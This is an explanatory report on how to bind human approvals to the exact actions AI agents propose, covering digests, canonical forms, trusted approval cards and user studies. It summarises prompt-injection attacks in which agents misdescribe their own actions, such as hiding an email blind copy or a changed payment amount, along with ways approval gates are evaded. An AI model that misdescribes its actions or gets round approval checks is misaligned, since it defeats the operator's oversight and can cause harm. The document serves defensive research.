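Some approvals are too broad from the start. To spare people repeated clicks, designers may let one approval cover a tool or a whole session. An operator who allows "switching commands for this session" while looking at B7 has also allowed B1. Software that runs AI agents often ties approvals only weakly to actions. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found that what executes could change after approval in four of the eight products where they could measure this.

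The remedy is binding, which means tying an approval to one exact proposal so that it cannot authorise another.

### The digest check

The system first writes the proposal in JSON, a common text format made up of named values:

```
{"action":"open","environment":"live grid","minutes":20,"requester":"overload model","state":4127,"target":"Eastfield B7"}
```

Here "minutes" is the time after which the executor closes the breaker again, and "state" is the version of the grid's switching state that the model used. The check then runs as follows:

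1. The system writes the complete proposal in canonical form and computes its SHA-256 digest.
2. The operator reads the proposal and approves it.
3. The system records the approval together with the digest, a random number that is valid once, and an expiry time such as 14:02:00.
4. When a request reaches the executor, the executor writes that request in canonical form and computes its digest again.
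5. The executor refuses if the new digest differs from the recorded one, if the approval has expired, or if it has already accepted the same random number.
6. Otherwise, the executor marks the number as used and carries out the action.

If B7 changes to B1 between steps 3 and 4, the digests differ and the executor rejects the action, whether the change was a correction or a fault. If someone does want to open B1, the operator receives a new proposal and decides again.

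The random number ensures that one approval leads to at most one opening. Without it, if the network delivered the same approved request twice, both copies would have the correct digest, and the second could open B7 again just after it had closed. The executor has to check the number and mark it as used in a single indivisible step, because otherwise two copies that arrive together could both pass the check. It should also mark the number before sending the command. If it crashes after marking the number but before sending the command, the operator has to approve again, which is a smaller problem than operating the breaker twice.

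Bernstein's *Approval cards v2* documents a version of this check in software that pauses an AI agent's actions for a human decision. The digest covers the whole card the operator sees, including the action, the agent's stated reason, the likely impact, how to undo the action and the expiry time. Each decision must return the card's exact digest. The software rejects a decision if the digest matches no card it has issued or if the decision arrives at or after the deadline. It checks the deadline against its own clock, so an expired approve button in a chat window has no effect, even if the chat program has restarted. Because the digest covers the displayed text, an investigator can later establish what the card showed the operator.

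### Why 20 and 20.0 need a canonical form

Suppose the approval software uses JavaScript, which writes a duration of twenty minutes as 20, and the executor uses Python, which writes it as 20.0 if the value is stored as a floating-point number. The durations are equal, but the digests differ, so the executor refuses a legitimate action. If this happens every day, staff will be tempted to loosen the check or turn it off.

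*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, RFC 8785, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, sets out rules that remove these differences. Software that follows them leaves out spaces between elements, sorts the names in a fixed order, writes every number in one fixed way and encodes the result as UTF-8, a standard way to turn text into bytes. For example, 4.50 becomes 4.5, and 20.0 becomes 20. The rules keep list items in their original order, which suits switching plans because opening B7 and then B9 may have different effects from opening them in reverse.

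Canonical form removes only differences in notation. "B7" and "b7" still give different digests, as do the number 20 and the text "20". Some accented letters have two encodings that look identical on a screen, and the specification deliberately leaves both unchanged. These remaining differences make the executor refuse too often, which is inconvenient but safe.

Very large numbers can cause the more dangerous error, in which two different proposals share a digest. The specification uses a standard number format that represents every whole number exactly only up to 9,007,199,254,740,992. The next whole number, ending in 993, is rounded down to that one. If two pieces of equipment had those identification numbers, a proposal for one would have the same canonical form as a proposal for the other. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text. They also forbid a proposal from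 using the same name twice at the same level. Without that rule, one program might act on the first "target" it finds and another on the last.

### Executing only the stored copy

Binding can also work without a comparison. The system saves the proposal on approval and sends the executor only the approval's reference number. The executor loads the saved proposal and runs it. If the saved proposal names B7 and some other message names B1, the executor ignores that message and opens B7. Since the executor never compares two texts, a formatting difference such as 20 versus 20.0 cannot cause a false refusal.

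Whether running the stored copy is better than refusing depends on why the two versions differ. If a fault garbled the message, the operator still wants B7 opened, and running the stored copy avoids a delay. But if an engineer changed B7 to B1 because the model had confused the two breakers, running the stored copy opens the wrong one. The digest check blocks the action in both cases, which gives people a chance to look at the mismatch. A system that runs stored copies therefore also needs a rule that any correction cancels the approval.

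The stored copy also has to stay unchanged. If a database repair rewrites B7 as B1, the system can detect the change only if it keeps a digest somewhere else and checks the copy against it before running the action. An executor that belongs to another organisation may have no access to the store. In that case, the system can send it the proposal with a signed approval that contains the digest.

### What the digest has to cover

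A digest protects only the text that goes into it. For the breaker, leaving out any one of five parts would open a gap:

| Part of the proposal | Breaker example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | B7 at Eastfield substation | The executor opens a B7 at another substation |
| Every argument | Open for 20 minutes | The breaker stays open for 200 minutes |
| Requester | The overload model | Another program uses the approval for its own request |
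| Environment | Live grid | An approval from a training exercise opens a real breaker |
| Version of the state | Grid state 4127 | The executor acts on a grid that the model never examined |

Values that the executor fills in later are easy to miss. If the proposal leaves the duration blank and the executor applies a default of 20 minutes, an engineer can raise the default to 200 without changing the digest. The software should fill in every default before the operator sees the proposal. It should also replace indirect descriptions with permanent identifiers. "The breaker on the most heavily loaded line" may refer to B7 at approval and B1 at execution, even though the text and its digest are the same.

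Designers also have to decide whether to include the AI's written explanation in the digest. Including it preserves a record of what persuaded the operator, but the approval would then become invalid if the model reworded its explanation, even if the action stayed the same. One solution is to compute two digests, one for the action and another for everything on the screen. The executor checks the first, and investigators can use both.

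### Checking that the state is still current

A digest still matches when the data is old, so the executor has to check separately that version 4127 is current. The grid software raises the version number whenever a switch moves or a line goes out of service, and the executor reads the current number just before acting. If it is no longer 4127, the executor refuses, and the AI model has to examine the new state before anyone approves again.

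Software teams face the same problem when several people and AI agents change one project. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every change should be labelled with the version it started from. If there is a newer version, somebody has to compare the change with it or rework the change to fit before the system accepts it. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle to an agent's individual actions. Any later approval triggers the full check again, and the server looks up the current facts itself instead of relying on what the model supplied.

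What counts as a new version largely determines whether the check is usable. Suppose the entire grid registers 600 changes an hour and an operator takes 30 seconds to decide, so that five changes happen in that time on average. If changes occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of no change is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 per cent, and the executor would refuse nearly every approval. If the version covers only switches that affect the flow through B7, and those change twice an hour, the chance rises to about 98 per cent. But the designers have to know which switches matter, and a mistake would let a dangerous change through.

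Version numbers also suit switch positions better than continuous measurements. The flow on a line changes constantly, so a new version for every megawatt of change would make approval impossible. A condition, such as the earlier one that the overload persists, works better for measurements.

*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński et al., 2025) describes an assistant for a particle detector at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, that would rely on conditions of this kind. The operator sees a preview of the low-level operations and confirms the command. The command software then checks the current state of the equipment and blocks the action if, for example, the beam is in an unexpected condition or another alarm conflicts with it. Checking these conditions would block fewer actions than checking a version number, which changes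 with every recorded update, but it can catch only the problems its designers listed. The first pilot would only give advice, not carry out commands.

A short gap remains between the check and the action. A database can close it by locking the record, or by checking and updating in one step. Engineers can't lock the state of a power grid, because a tree may hit a line at any moment, but they can keep the gap to a fraction of a second. The automatic protection on the equipment has to handle anything that happens in that time.

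### The European payment rule

Banks had to solve a version of this problem before AI agents existed. Customers often confirm an online payment by entering a code or approving it on a phone. If the code showed only that the customer was present, it could also authorise a different payment. According to the European Banking Authority's summary, Article 97(2) of the EU's second Payment Services Directive therefore requires banks and other payment providers to link the authentication for remote electronic payments to a specific amount and payee. Lawyers call this dynamic linking.

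Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the regulation that implements the directive, sets out the detailed requirements. The provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. The code the provider accepts must match the amount and payee the payer originally agreed to, and any change to either must invalidate it. For example, a code for paying a plumber €50 cannot authorise a payment of €500, or a €50 payment to somebody else. The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen throughout the process, because a correctly linked code may not protect the payer if the screen shows the wrong payee.

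The law does not require a particular technology. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mention one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible bases for the authentication code. The EBA was similarly flexible when asked about security devices that have only number keys and cannot process the letters in an international account number (IBAN). It said the code could include a meaningful part of the IBAN, or none of it, provided that the payment still met all the requirements of Article 5(1). A bank that leaves the payee out of the code has to secure the link between them in some other way. For instance, it could store the agreed payee on its own server and execute only that stored payment.

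The rule is less strict for batches, where the code has to be specific to the total amount and the listed payees. Suppose a company approves €100 for one supplier and €900 for another. If the amounts are swapped, the total and the payees stay the same, so a code that met only this minimum would remain valid, but a digest of the complete list would change.

Dynamic linking also has no equivalent of the state version, so two colleagues can each approve the same invoice, with the right amount and payee, and the company pays twice. A payer may also approve an account number without realising that it belongs to a stranger. Proposed EU payment rules would address this by extending checks that the payee's name matches the account, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The Council of the EU adopted its position on the rules on 29 October 2026, but in mid-November the European Parliament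 had yet to adopt them.

### The Verifiable Action Card

Web browsers that act for their users need a similar link, because an AI agent may send money or messages from accounts where the user is already logged in. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built one into a working browser. Their design has five components:

- **Origin labels:** The browser marks whether each piece of text came from the user's instruction or from a web page.
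- **Action description:** Before the agent submits a form, the browser reads the real destination, recipient, amount and any attached file from the form itself. It does not rely on the button's label or the AI's summary.
- **Confirmation card:** The browser shows these details in its own interface, which the web page cannot alter. "Deny" is the most prominent choice.
- **Risk check:** The browser flags an action if the user never mentioned the recipient or amount, or if the user asked only for information and the agent is about to submit something.
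- **Execution binding:** After approval, the browser inspects the outgoing request and stops it if the recipient or amount has changed.

The last component compares selected values instead of a digest of the whole request. It ignores spacing and capitalization in the recipient's details and differences in how an amount is written, so harmless variations do not block the action. Such rules need care, because one that kept only the digits of an amount would treat 20.00 and 2000 as equal. Comparing only selected values can also miss changes to the rest of the request. Another passage of the paper adds the type of action and the destination to the comparison, but neither version includes the attached file, although the card displays it.

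The researchers tested the browser on 24 scenarios. In 13 of them, a web page tried to bring about an action that the user did not want, and the other 11 were legitimate tasks. The main results combine 293 trials with five AI models, some of them without the origin labels:

| Kind of confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Confirmations per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
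| None | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Conventional, based on the page's own label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |

The card had almost no effect on how many legitimate tasks the agents completed. They failed about a fifth of these tasks even without confirmation, and the researchers recorded no case in which the card wrongly blocked one. Attack success ranged from 68 to 100 per cent across the models without any confirmation, and fell to zero for all of them with the card. It stayed at zero when the researchers turned off the origin labels. They tested only two of the models on the full set of scenarios, three times each, and tested the others once on part of an earlier version.

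A program stood in for the human approver, and its rule depended on the interface. With the card, it denied every action that the browser had flagged as high-risk. With the conventional dialog, it denied an action only if the visible description contained an alarming verb that did not fit the task. The result of zero therefore shows that the browser flagged or stopped every attack that reached the point of approval, but not how often a busy person would read the card and respond correctly. The difference between 72 per cent and zero is also partly due to the different rules, because the program never overlooked a warning on the card. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that distracted users would do worse and call for a study with people.

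The experiment tested the card as a whole more than it tested binding, because the risk check and the accurate description could stop most of the attacks before approval. The final comparison decided the outcome where the recipient changed after approval, but the researchers left a systematic test of such changes to future work.

### Side effects that the digest does not cover

A digest fixes the request, but the same request can have different effects depending on where it runs. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) demonstrates this with a harmless task in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The example uses git, a program that records the history of a software project, where a "commit" saves selected changes to that history.

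The operator has approved the command `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves the selected changes with the note "wip" (work in progress). But the project contains a hook, a script that git runs automatically before each commit, and this one selects every changed file. The commit therefore includes an unfinished edit to a notes file that the operator did not mean to save. The digest still matches because the agent ran exactly the command the operator approved.

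This happened in 9 of 20 runs (45 per cent; 95 per cent confidence interval 26 to 66 per cent). In ten other runs, the agent tried a narrower command, such as one naming only the intended file, and Claude Code refused it because it did not match the approved text. Exact matching blocked the more careful command and allowed the one with the unwanted side effect. In the remaining run, the agent did not try to commit anything.

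The 45 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often this happens in everyday work. Wang installed the hook for the experiment, used a single coding agent and model, and found that summaries of earlier sessions had leaked into the runs. Wang also defined in advance what the approval should cover, without asking real operators what they would have expected it to cover.

Wang then designed an approval token that binds seven items: the person who approved, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the permitted scope and the expiry time. A secret key protects the token against forgery. Replaying the 20 recorded runs through the token check reduced the unwanted commits from nine (45 per cent) to eight (40 per cent). The statistical test for such before-and-after pairs considers only the runs whose outcome changed. Only one did, so the test provides no evidence of a real effect (p = 1).

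Even that one success came about because the agent had added a harmless status command after the approved one, not because of the hook. Claude Code allowed the addition, but the token check required an exact match and refused. In a live run with the token check switched on, the check allowed the approved commit, and the hook again added the notes file.

A version check would not have helped either, because the hook was already there when the approval took effect and the project's state did not change before execution. Wang concludes that the system would have to examine an action's likely effects before anyone approves it, for instance by analysing the project's hooks, but did not test this.

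For digital work, the operator can sometimes approve the result instead of the command. The system could run the commit in a separate copy of the project, compute a digest of the result and show the operator which files the commit contains. The operator would see the unwanted notes file before approving, and the system would publish only a result with the same digest.

The control room has no separate copy of the grid on which to test opening breaker B7. It can only simulate the opening, and the simulation may leave out an automatic scheme that opens B9 seconds later when the power shifts. The proposal can state the expected result, such as "B7 open, all other breakers unchanged", and the system can compare this with the real switch positions after the command. If B9 has also opened, the operator finds out straight away, but too late to prevent it.

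## Making the approval screen describe the real action

The digest check compares two records that only machines read, so it can pass even when the approval screen misdescribes the action. Suppose the stored proposal is to open breaker B7 for 200 minutes, but the screen shows "Open B7 for 20 minutes". The operator approves, the digests match, and the executor opens the breaker for 200 minutes, although the screen never showed that duration.

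People who design digital signatures call the missing requirement "what you see is what you sign", meaning that the screen must show the signer exactly the content that the signature covers. Kodathala and colleagues note that this fails whenever a party that gains from a mismatch controls the display. Bernstein's approval cards add the displayed text to the digest, which preserves evidence of what the operator read but doesn't ensure that the text was accurate.

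### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Several people had to sign before the wallet released money. They reviewed transactions on a web page run by another company, Safe, and the attackers had altered that page to show a routine transfer to another of Bybit's own wallets. The signers were actually signing an instruction that changed the wallet's controlling software and gave the attackers control of the wallet.

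The signatures were genuine and the blockchain carried out the signed instruction, so a digest check would have passed. Requiring several signers gave little protection because they all relied on the same page. Signers of such wallets usually confirm on a hardware device with its own screen, but these devices often showed complex instructions as code or a digest, which few people can interpret. The industry calls approving such a display "blind signing".

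Since the theft, wallet makers have promoted "clear signing", in which the device itself translates the instruction into a named action, a recipient and an amount. Developers have also published tools that recompute a transaction's digest on a separate computer so that signers can compare it with the one on their device. Signers using these tools have to compare long strings of characters, which people do less reliably than reading the sentence that clear signing displays.

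### How often descriptions and code differ

Blockchain-based organisations are a rare case where mismatches can be counted, because both the descriptions and the code are public. Members vote on a proposal after reading its description, and if it passes, the attached code runs automatically. *Mind the Gap* examined 10,190 executed proposals from 358 such organisations on Ethereum. Its software tried to run each proposal's code on a copy of the blockchain as it stood just after submission. This worked for 9,098 proposals, and the software listed the resulting actions. A language model then looked for a passage in the description that justified each action.

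The software flagged 671 proposals. Manual review confirmed 544 mismatches, about 5 per cent of all the proposals, and left 127 unresolved because only the projects could explain what they had intended. The researchers judged 69 of the confirmed cases malicious and 475 careless.

A malicious proposal at an organisation called Fei described a sale of tokens for 94,000 DAI, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. It closely resembled a sale that members had approved before, but its code gave someone else administrative control of the system. Another organisation passed a proposal whose entire description was the letter "a" and whose code moved 90 ether. The careless cases had similar gaps between description and code but involved no theft. For example, one "update" also changed who held administrative rights.

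A separate count gives a much higher rate. Two experts labelled 3,864 proposals and found that 893, or 23 per cent, contained at least one action that the description neither mentioned nor implied. The detector found 98.3 per cent of these mismatches, and 81.7 per cent of its warnings were correct. At those rates it should raise more than a thousand warnings on the labelled set alone, more than it raised in the whole scan, so the two counts are hard to reconcile. The 5 per cent figure is therefore safer as a minimum than as an estimate. Neither figure measures how often AI systems misdescribe their own proposals, since people presumably wrote most of these descriptions.

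The way a reviewer puts the question also affects how many mismatches are found. On a smaller set of 144 proposals, the researchers asked the model GPT-4o directly whether the code did anything hidden, and it found 47 per cent of the mismatches. It found 83 per cent when it had to find a justification for each action separately. It found all of them once the researchers added a rule that the description must give an explicit address, amount or named operation for any transfer of money or control, but about a fifth of its warnings were then false.

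### Why the AI's own account cannot serve as the description

If the AI model that selected an action also writes its description, whatever corrupts the action can corrupt the description too, even when the explanation is fluent and gives reasons. If the model has confused breaker B7 with B1, it will probably describe the intended breaker rather than the one in the stored proposal. If an attacker has steered the model through instructions hidden in a web page or an email, the attacker can also dictate the explanation.

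Kodathala and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The compromised agent adds a blind copy to an outside address, then describes the email accurately but omits the copy, so even a careful reader has no reason to object. The researchers tested 15 language models as approvers, and all of them approved the email when shown this description but refused it when shown a list of the real recipients instead.

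A signature does not help if the user relies on the agent's description of the action. The researchers confirmed this with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically. In the attack it found, the agent writes "send 5 to alice" above a payment of 500 to the attacker. The user approves, and the user's device signs the digest of the 500 payment. Anyone who checks the signature later will find it valid.

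The operator can still use the model's explanation to understand why it proposed an action, for example because a line was overloaded. The screen needs to show that explanation separately from the description of the action and label it as coming from the AI.

### Building the description from the stored proposal

The alternative is trusted rendering, in which software that the AI system cannot alter builds the description from the stored proposal. The Verifiable Action Card does this for web forms. Kodathala and colleagues built a more general version called ASU (Agent Step-Up). It runs on a separate machine, called a gateway, between the agent and the tools that the agent wants to use:

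1. The agent sends the gateway a proposal, with an optional explanation.
2. The gateway writes the proposal in canonical form, stores it and computes its digest.
3. The gateway builds a card from the stored proposal and displays it on the user's phone.
4. If the user approves, the phone signs a message that contains the digest.
5. The gateway checks the signature and runs the stored proposal. If the agent has meanwhile sent different values, the gateway refuses.

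The agent never receives the card and cannot change its wording. For B7, the card might read "OPEN breaker B7, Eastfield substation, live grid. Close again after 200 minutes." The number of minutes comes from the field the executor will use, so the card shows 200 even if the model wrote 20 in its explanation.

The stored values may themselves come from an attacker, however, and an accurate copy of a misleading value still misleads. The researchers tested several tricks of this kind and gave the card a rule against each:

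| Trick | Rule for the card |
|---|---|
| Thousands of blank characters push a harmful command off the screen | Replace the blanks with a visible count and flag the command |
| The agent names a field "Verified by client" so that it looks like a label from the system | Show names that the agent chose only in a separate section, with a fixed prefix |
| A second recipient sits in a minor field, such as the blind copy of an email | List every recipient in the title |
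| Two different proposals produce the same card | Show each value in quotation marks with its type, and test that different digests give different cards |

The last trick worked against the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. MCP lets a tool's server ask the user for confirmation, and the server writes the question. In the researchers' test, the server asked the same question for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another, and both payments went ahead after the user's side accepted. The MCP specification already directs sensitive requests to a different procedure, so the weakness lies in using the simple form for payments.

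A sample card for Google's Agent Payments Protocol had a milder version of the same problem. The signed record identifies the payee by a unique number, but the card showed only a name the merchant had chosen, so two payees could look the same. A card that shows "B7" without naming the substation has this flaw too.

### What agent software does by default

Developers usually build agents on an existing runtime, a software framework that runs the model, calls its tools and can pause for approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes. They wrote a test program for each and replaced the AI model with a simple stand-in, so the results would not depend on a model's behaviour. They ran nine of the runtimes and read the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One runtime, smolagents, has no built-in approval step.

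The substitution of actions after approval was one weakness among several:

| Property | Finding |
|---|---|
| The approved action stays fixed until it runs | Three of eight pass, one passes in part, four fail |
| One approval leads to one execution, even if the software returns to an earlier saved state | Five runtimes execute the action twice |
| The runtime limits how many approvals an agent can request | None of the seven measured |
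| The runtime keeps a signed record that an outsider can check | None |
| The runtime supplies a card that exposes invisible characters and limits length | Only OpenClaw |

The OpenAI Agents SDK, MCP and AutoGen's code-approval feature passed the test for keeping the action fixed. In LangGraph, Agno and Pydantic AI, whoever could resume a paused run could also change what it would do. The findings on records and cards come from reading code and documentation, which is weaker evidence than a test.

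Every runtime that stores an action as separate values leaves the approval screen to the developer, so trusted rendering is possible but optional. A developer can show the model's own summary beside an approve button, and the runtime will not prevent it. Developers can also close several of the gaps themselves, so the audit describes the runtimes' defaults, not the behavior of finished products. The researchers wrote test procedures for three finished products, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, but did not run them.

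### How much the card helped simulated and AI approvers

The researchers measured the card's effect using 609 pairings of a legitimate task and an attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. In each, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the attacker's action. A program stood in for the approver and compared what it was shown with the user's task.

The attack succeeded in 54 per cent of cases when the approver saw the agent's description (95 per cent confidence interval 42 to 65) and in 3 per cent when it saw the card (0 to 11). The attacks that succeeded despite the card used actions, such as opening a web page, that the system allowed without asking for approval. This approver never overlooked a difference on the card, so the result shows how much the card makes visible, some of which a person would probably miss.

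Another simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever the screen displayed it. The card made no difference for this approver, and attacks still succeeded 54 per cent of the time, because labelling the explanation as untrusted protects only people who heed the label. Removing the explanation from the card reduced the success rate to 5 per cent.

Showing too little also let more attacks through. With a card that showed only the payee and amount, the two details at the centre of the European payment rule, 20 per cent of attacks got through, compared with 6 per cent with the full card. An email has neither a payee nor an amount, so the short card hid the changes that mattered. The approver in this comparison read only the most prominent fields and missed differences at rates the researchers had assumed.

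Some products already let a language model approve an agent's actions in place of a person. The researchers therefore tested 15 models from nine companies on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. Each model judged every case four times in each display format.

| Share refused | Agent's description | Trusted card |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, all models | 30% | 98% |
| Attacks, weakest to strongest model | 13% to 52% | 90% to 100% |
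| Harmless requests | 0% | 16% |

The models caught none of the attacks that left something out of the description. They caught 96 per cent of the attacks that used look-alike web addresses even without the card, because the agent's description repeated the suspicious address. With the card, the hardest attacks to catch were those that replaced one plausible value with another, and the models still refused 88 per cent of them.

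The design of the test caused most of the refusals of harmless requests. The card displayed placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real reports and messages, and the models objected to that text in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those objections, the refusal rate for harmless requests falls to about 2 per cent. Real cards can also lead to such refusals, since an approver who sees more details has more reasons to say no.

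Showing the approval card on a phone added no measurable protection over showing it on the agent's own computer. The results were the same in 137 of 140 combinations of attack, approver and settings, and the other three differed only because the phone version offered an "allow similar actions" option. But the attacker in these tests never controlled the computer's display, so the tests couldn't show whether a phone would help in that case.

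Bybit's attackers controlled the display, and a phone protects against that only if its card comes from a source they have not compromised. In ASU, the phone's signing component does not show what it signs. The user instead sees a web page from the gateway, and the mathematical proof depends on that page being accurate. A phone that loads its card from a compromised page would have the same problem as Bybit.

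The card also left the problem of repeated requests largely unsolved. An agent that kept asking obtained an approval in 45 to 60 per cent of trials, even when the gateway limited how often it could ask. No people took part in these experiments. The simulated approvers' error rates are assumptions, and the language models' results are weak evidence of how a tired operator would read the same card.

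### A grid assistant that cannot write its own numbers

An approval also depends on the figures an operator reads before deciding. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) applies trusted rendering to those figures. Its assistant answers questions about a computer model of the Greek transmission grid. The language model selects which analysis to run, and conventional software does the calculations.

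Each result receives an identifier such as F1, which the software links to a value, a unit, a time and the analysis that produced it. The language model may refer to F1 in its answer but may not write the number. A separate control layer inserts the value. If the model types a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows a standard summary of the results. Every answer ends with a list of the figures it used and where they came from.

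The same layer handles approvals. Three of the assistant's nine tools require approval: one simulates losing a power line, and two run forecasting jobs. None of the three operates real equipment. When the model proposes one of these actions, the layer issues an approval token tied to the user, the session, the tool and its exact arguments. The token works once and expires after five minutes by default.

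Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks three times with each of four language models, for a total of 1,416 runs. Some tasks tried to trick the assistant, for example by claiming authority to skip approval. The assistant did not carry out an unapproved action or deliver a number unsupported by the calculations in any run. The layer added only 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

The researchers then removed the layer and repeated the tasks with one of the models. In all 45 runs that required approval, the model carried out the action without it, as expected without an approval gate. Every figure was supported in only 107 of 273 answers, or 39.2 per cent. That drop reflects several changes at once, because the model also received raw data and was told to write its answers directly. When the researchers turned off only the summaries and the check on typed numbers, 9 of 132 answers, about 7 per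 cent, contained unsupported figures.

An interface can display a number correctly even when it is not the number the operator requested. In a larger series of runs with the main model, 11 of 310 ordinary requests led to the wrong data, date, hour or count. In one case, the assistant was asked about wind power and returned the figure for solar. The figure was labelled correctly, but an operator could have noticed the error only by reading the label. In three other runs, the request was to simulate the loss of two lines, but the proposal listed only one. The approval gate correctly held the incomplete proposal for a decision.

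The language model still writes the words around the numbers, so it could call a narrow safety margin comfortable. The tests also used a program in place of a human operator, and it approved the proposals automatically. Mylonas and colleagues plan a control-room study to test whether real operators catch errors such as the solar figure.

### Whether people notice a mismatch

The longest-running body of evidence from human users comes from encrypted messaging. Two people who want to rule out an eavesdropper can compare key fingerprints, which are digests of their encryption keys. An attacker cannot produce an identical fingerprint but can search for a similar one that people may mistake for the original.

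Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, asked 1,047 people online to decide whether a code on a business card matched one on a phone. In the attacks, the two codes shared 80 of their 112 bits, including those at the beginning and end, where people tend to look.

| Form of the fingerprint | Attacks missed | Average time per comparison |
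|---|---|---|
| Digits and the letters a to f | 10.4% | 11.2 seconds |
| Digits only | 6.3% | 10.6 seconds |
| Computer-generated sentences | 3.0% | 12.3 seconds |

These conditions favoured the participants, who knew they were looking for mismatches and had no other task. Roughly one comparison in ten was an attack, and the researchers' pilot study had shown that people detect more attacks when attacks are frequent. Someone who approves hundreds of correct proposals for each false one would probably do worse.

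Other experiments suggest that the design of the comparison makes a large difference. In *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?*, Tan, Bauer and colleagues (2017) simulated an attack on 661 people, each of whom compared fingerprints using one of several text or picture designs. The attack succeeded 6 per cent of the time with the best design and 72 per cent with the worst.

In a study with 162 participants, *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* found that people took more time to compare longer numeric fingerprints and made more errors. A SHA-256 digest has 64 characters, more than twice the 28 that Dechand's participants compared (first row of the table). Some people never reach the comparison. *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Fingerprints* (2021) cites an experiment with the messaging app Signal in which 21 of 28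 computer science students could not work out how to verify a contact's key.

Bank transfers are closer to the operator's task, because the customer makes the check as a step towards getting something else done. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) studied online banking in which the bank texts the customer the destination account and a confirmation code. In a simulated bank, the researchers changed the account number as a hacker might. According to iTnews' *Web banking risk down to human error*, the attack succeeded in 21 per cent of cases when at least five digits had changed and in 61 per cent when only one had.

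The text message in this experiment correctly showed the account that would receive the money, as a trusted card would, and many customers copied the code anyway. An operator using the B7 card can likewise approve "200 minutes" after expecting 20, even though the correct number is on the screen.

The figure was even lower for voting machines. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard and colleagues (2020) set up a realistic polling place for 241 participants and altered one choice on every printed ballot. Without prompting, 40 per cent of participants looked over the printout and 6.6 per cent told a poll worker that something was wrong. Carefully designed instructions improved the results.

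People caught most attacks when comparing was their only job and far fewer when they were paying a bill or casting a vote, although the experiments differ too much to compare their percentages directly. Approving an AI system's proposals is more like paying or voting than like the fingerprint test, so the 3 per cent in the table is a poor guide to what an approval screen can achieve.

### Dividing the comparisons between machines and people

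If a machine has both values and a clear rule for comparing them, it should do the comparison. Dechand and colleagues explain that software can compare long values in full, while people need short ones and may accept a partial match. An operator should never have to compare digests by eye. If two devices aren't connected, one can display the digest as a QR code for the other to scan.

People are needed when one side of the comparison is something only they know. The operator may know, for example, that a repair crew is working on the neighbouring line or that the town's hospital is testing its backup generator tonight, and no digest contains that information.

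| Comparison for B7 | Who should make it |
|---|---|
| Digest at approval and digest at execution | Machine |
| Breaker's displayed name and its permanent identifier | Machine |
| Proposed duration and the usual duration for this breaker | Machine, which marks an unusual value on the card |
| Proposal and the operator's written instruction | Machine first, then the operator |
| Expected effect and what the operator knows about the situation | Operator |

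If the approval screen marks unusual values, the operator can judge whether they are right without first having to find them. "Close again after 200 minutes (usually 20)" shows the operator what to check, whereas a plain "200 minutes" relies on them to remember the normal figure. The trusted software has to make the comparison with past durations, because a compromised model could label any value as normal.

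A language model can help compare a proposal with a written instruction, and the approver tests suggest that it does this well when it is given the real action. It would probably have flagged that the Greek assistant proposed one line instead of two. But an attacker can also write text aimed at the model. In *Mind the Gap*, instructions hidden in a proposal's description changed the detector's verdict in up to 60 per cent of cases. Separating the description from the detector's own instructions reduced this to 4 per cent. A model is therefore useful for screening proposals before the operator decides, but it is risky to let it decide in the operator's place.

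Asking operators to approve fewer actions might leave them more attention for each request, but the evidence is thin. Kodathala and colleagues simulated approvers who grew more careless with every request. Attacks succeeded in 35 per cent of sessions when the system asked about everything, in 31 per cent when it asked only about amounts and new payees, and in 62 per cent when it never asked. Most of the successes under the selective policy came from actions the system allowed without asking. The ranking of the three policies also changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so these figures are not enough to decide how often a real control room should ask.

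Designers might also try to force attention by making the operator pick the correct value from several choices. Tan and colleagues tested this method for key fingerprints and found that it performed poorly, although it had looked effective. It may work better for breakers, because picking "B7, 20 minutes" from a short list is easier than picking a string of random characters. A control room should still test it with its own operators before relying on it.

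## Operating modes the operator cannot see

An approval card can describe a proposal correctly and still leave the operator mistaken about what approving it will do, because the effect also depends on the system's mode. Mode confusion is hard for operators to notice because the command they give is often right for the mode they think the system is in, so nothing prompts them to check it.

### Air Inter 148: one number with two meanings

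On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died.

The pilots could use flight path angle mode to set the autopilot's descent as an angle in degrees, or vertical speed mode to set it as a rate in feet per minute. Both modes used the same knob and display window. The window showed vertical speeds in hundreds of feet per minute, so "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, while "-3.3" meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The button that switched modes was some distance from the knob.

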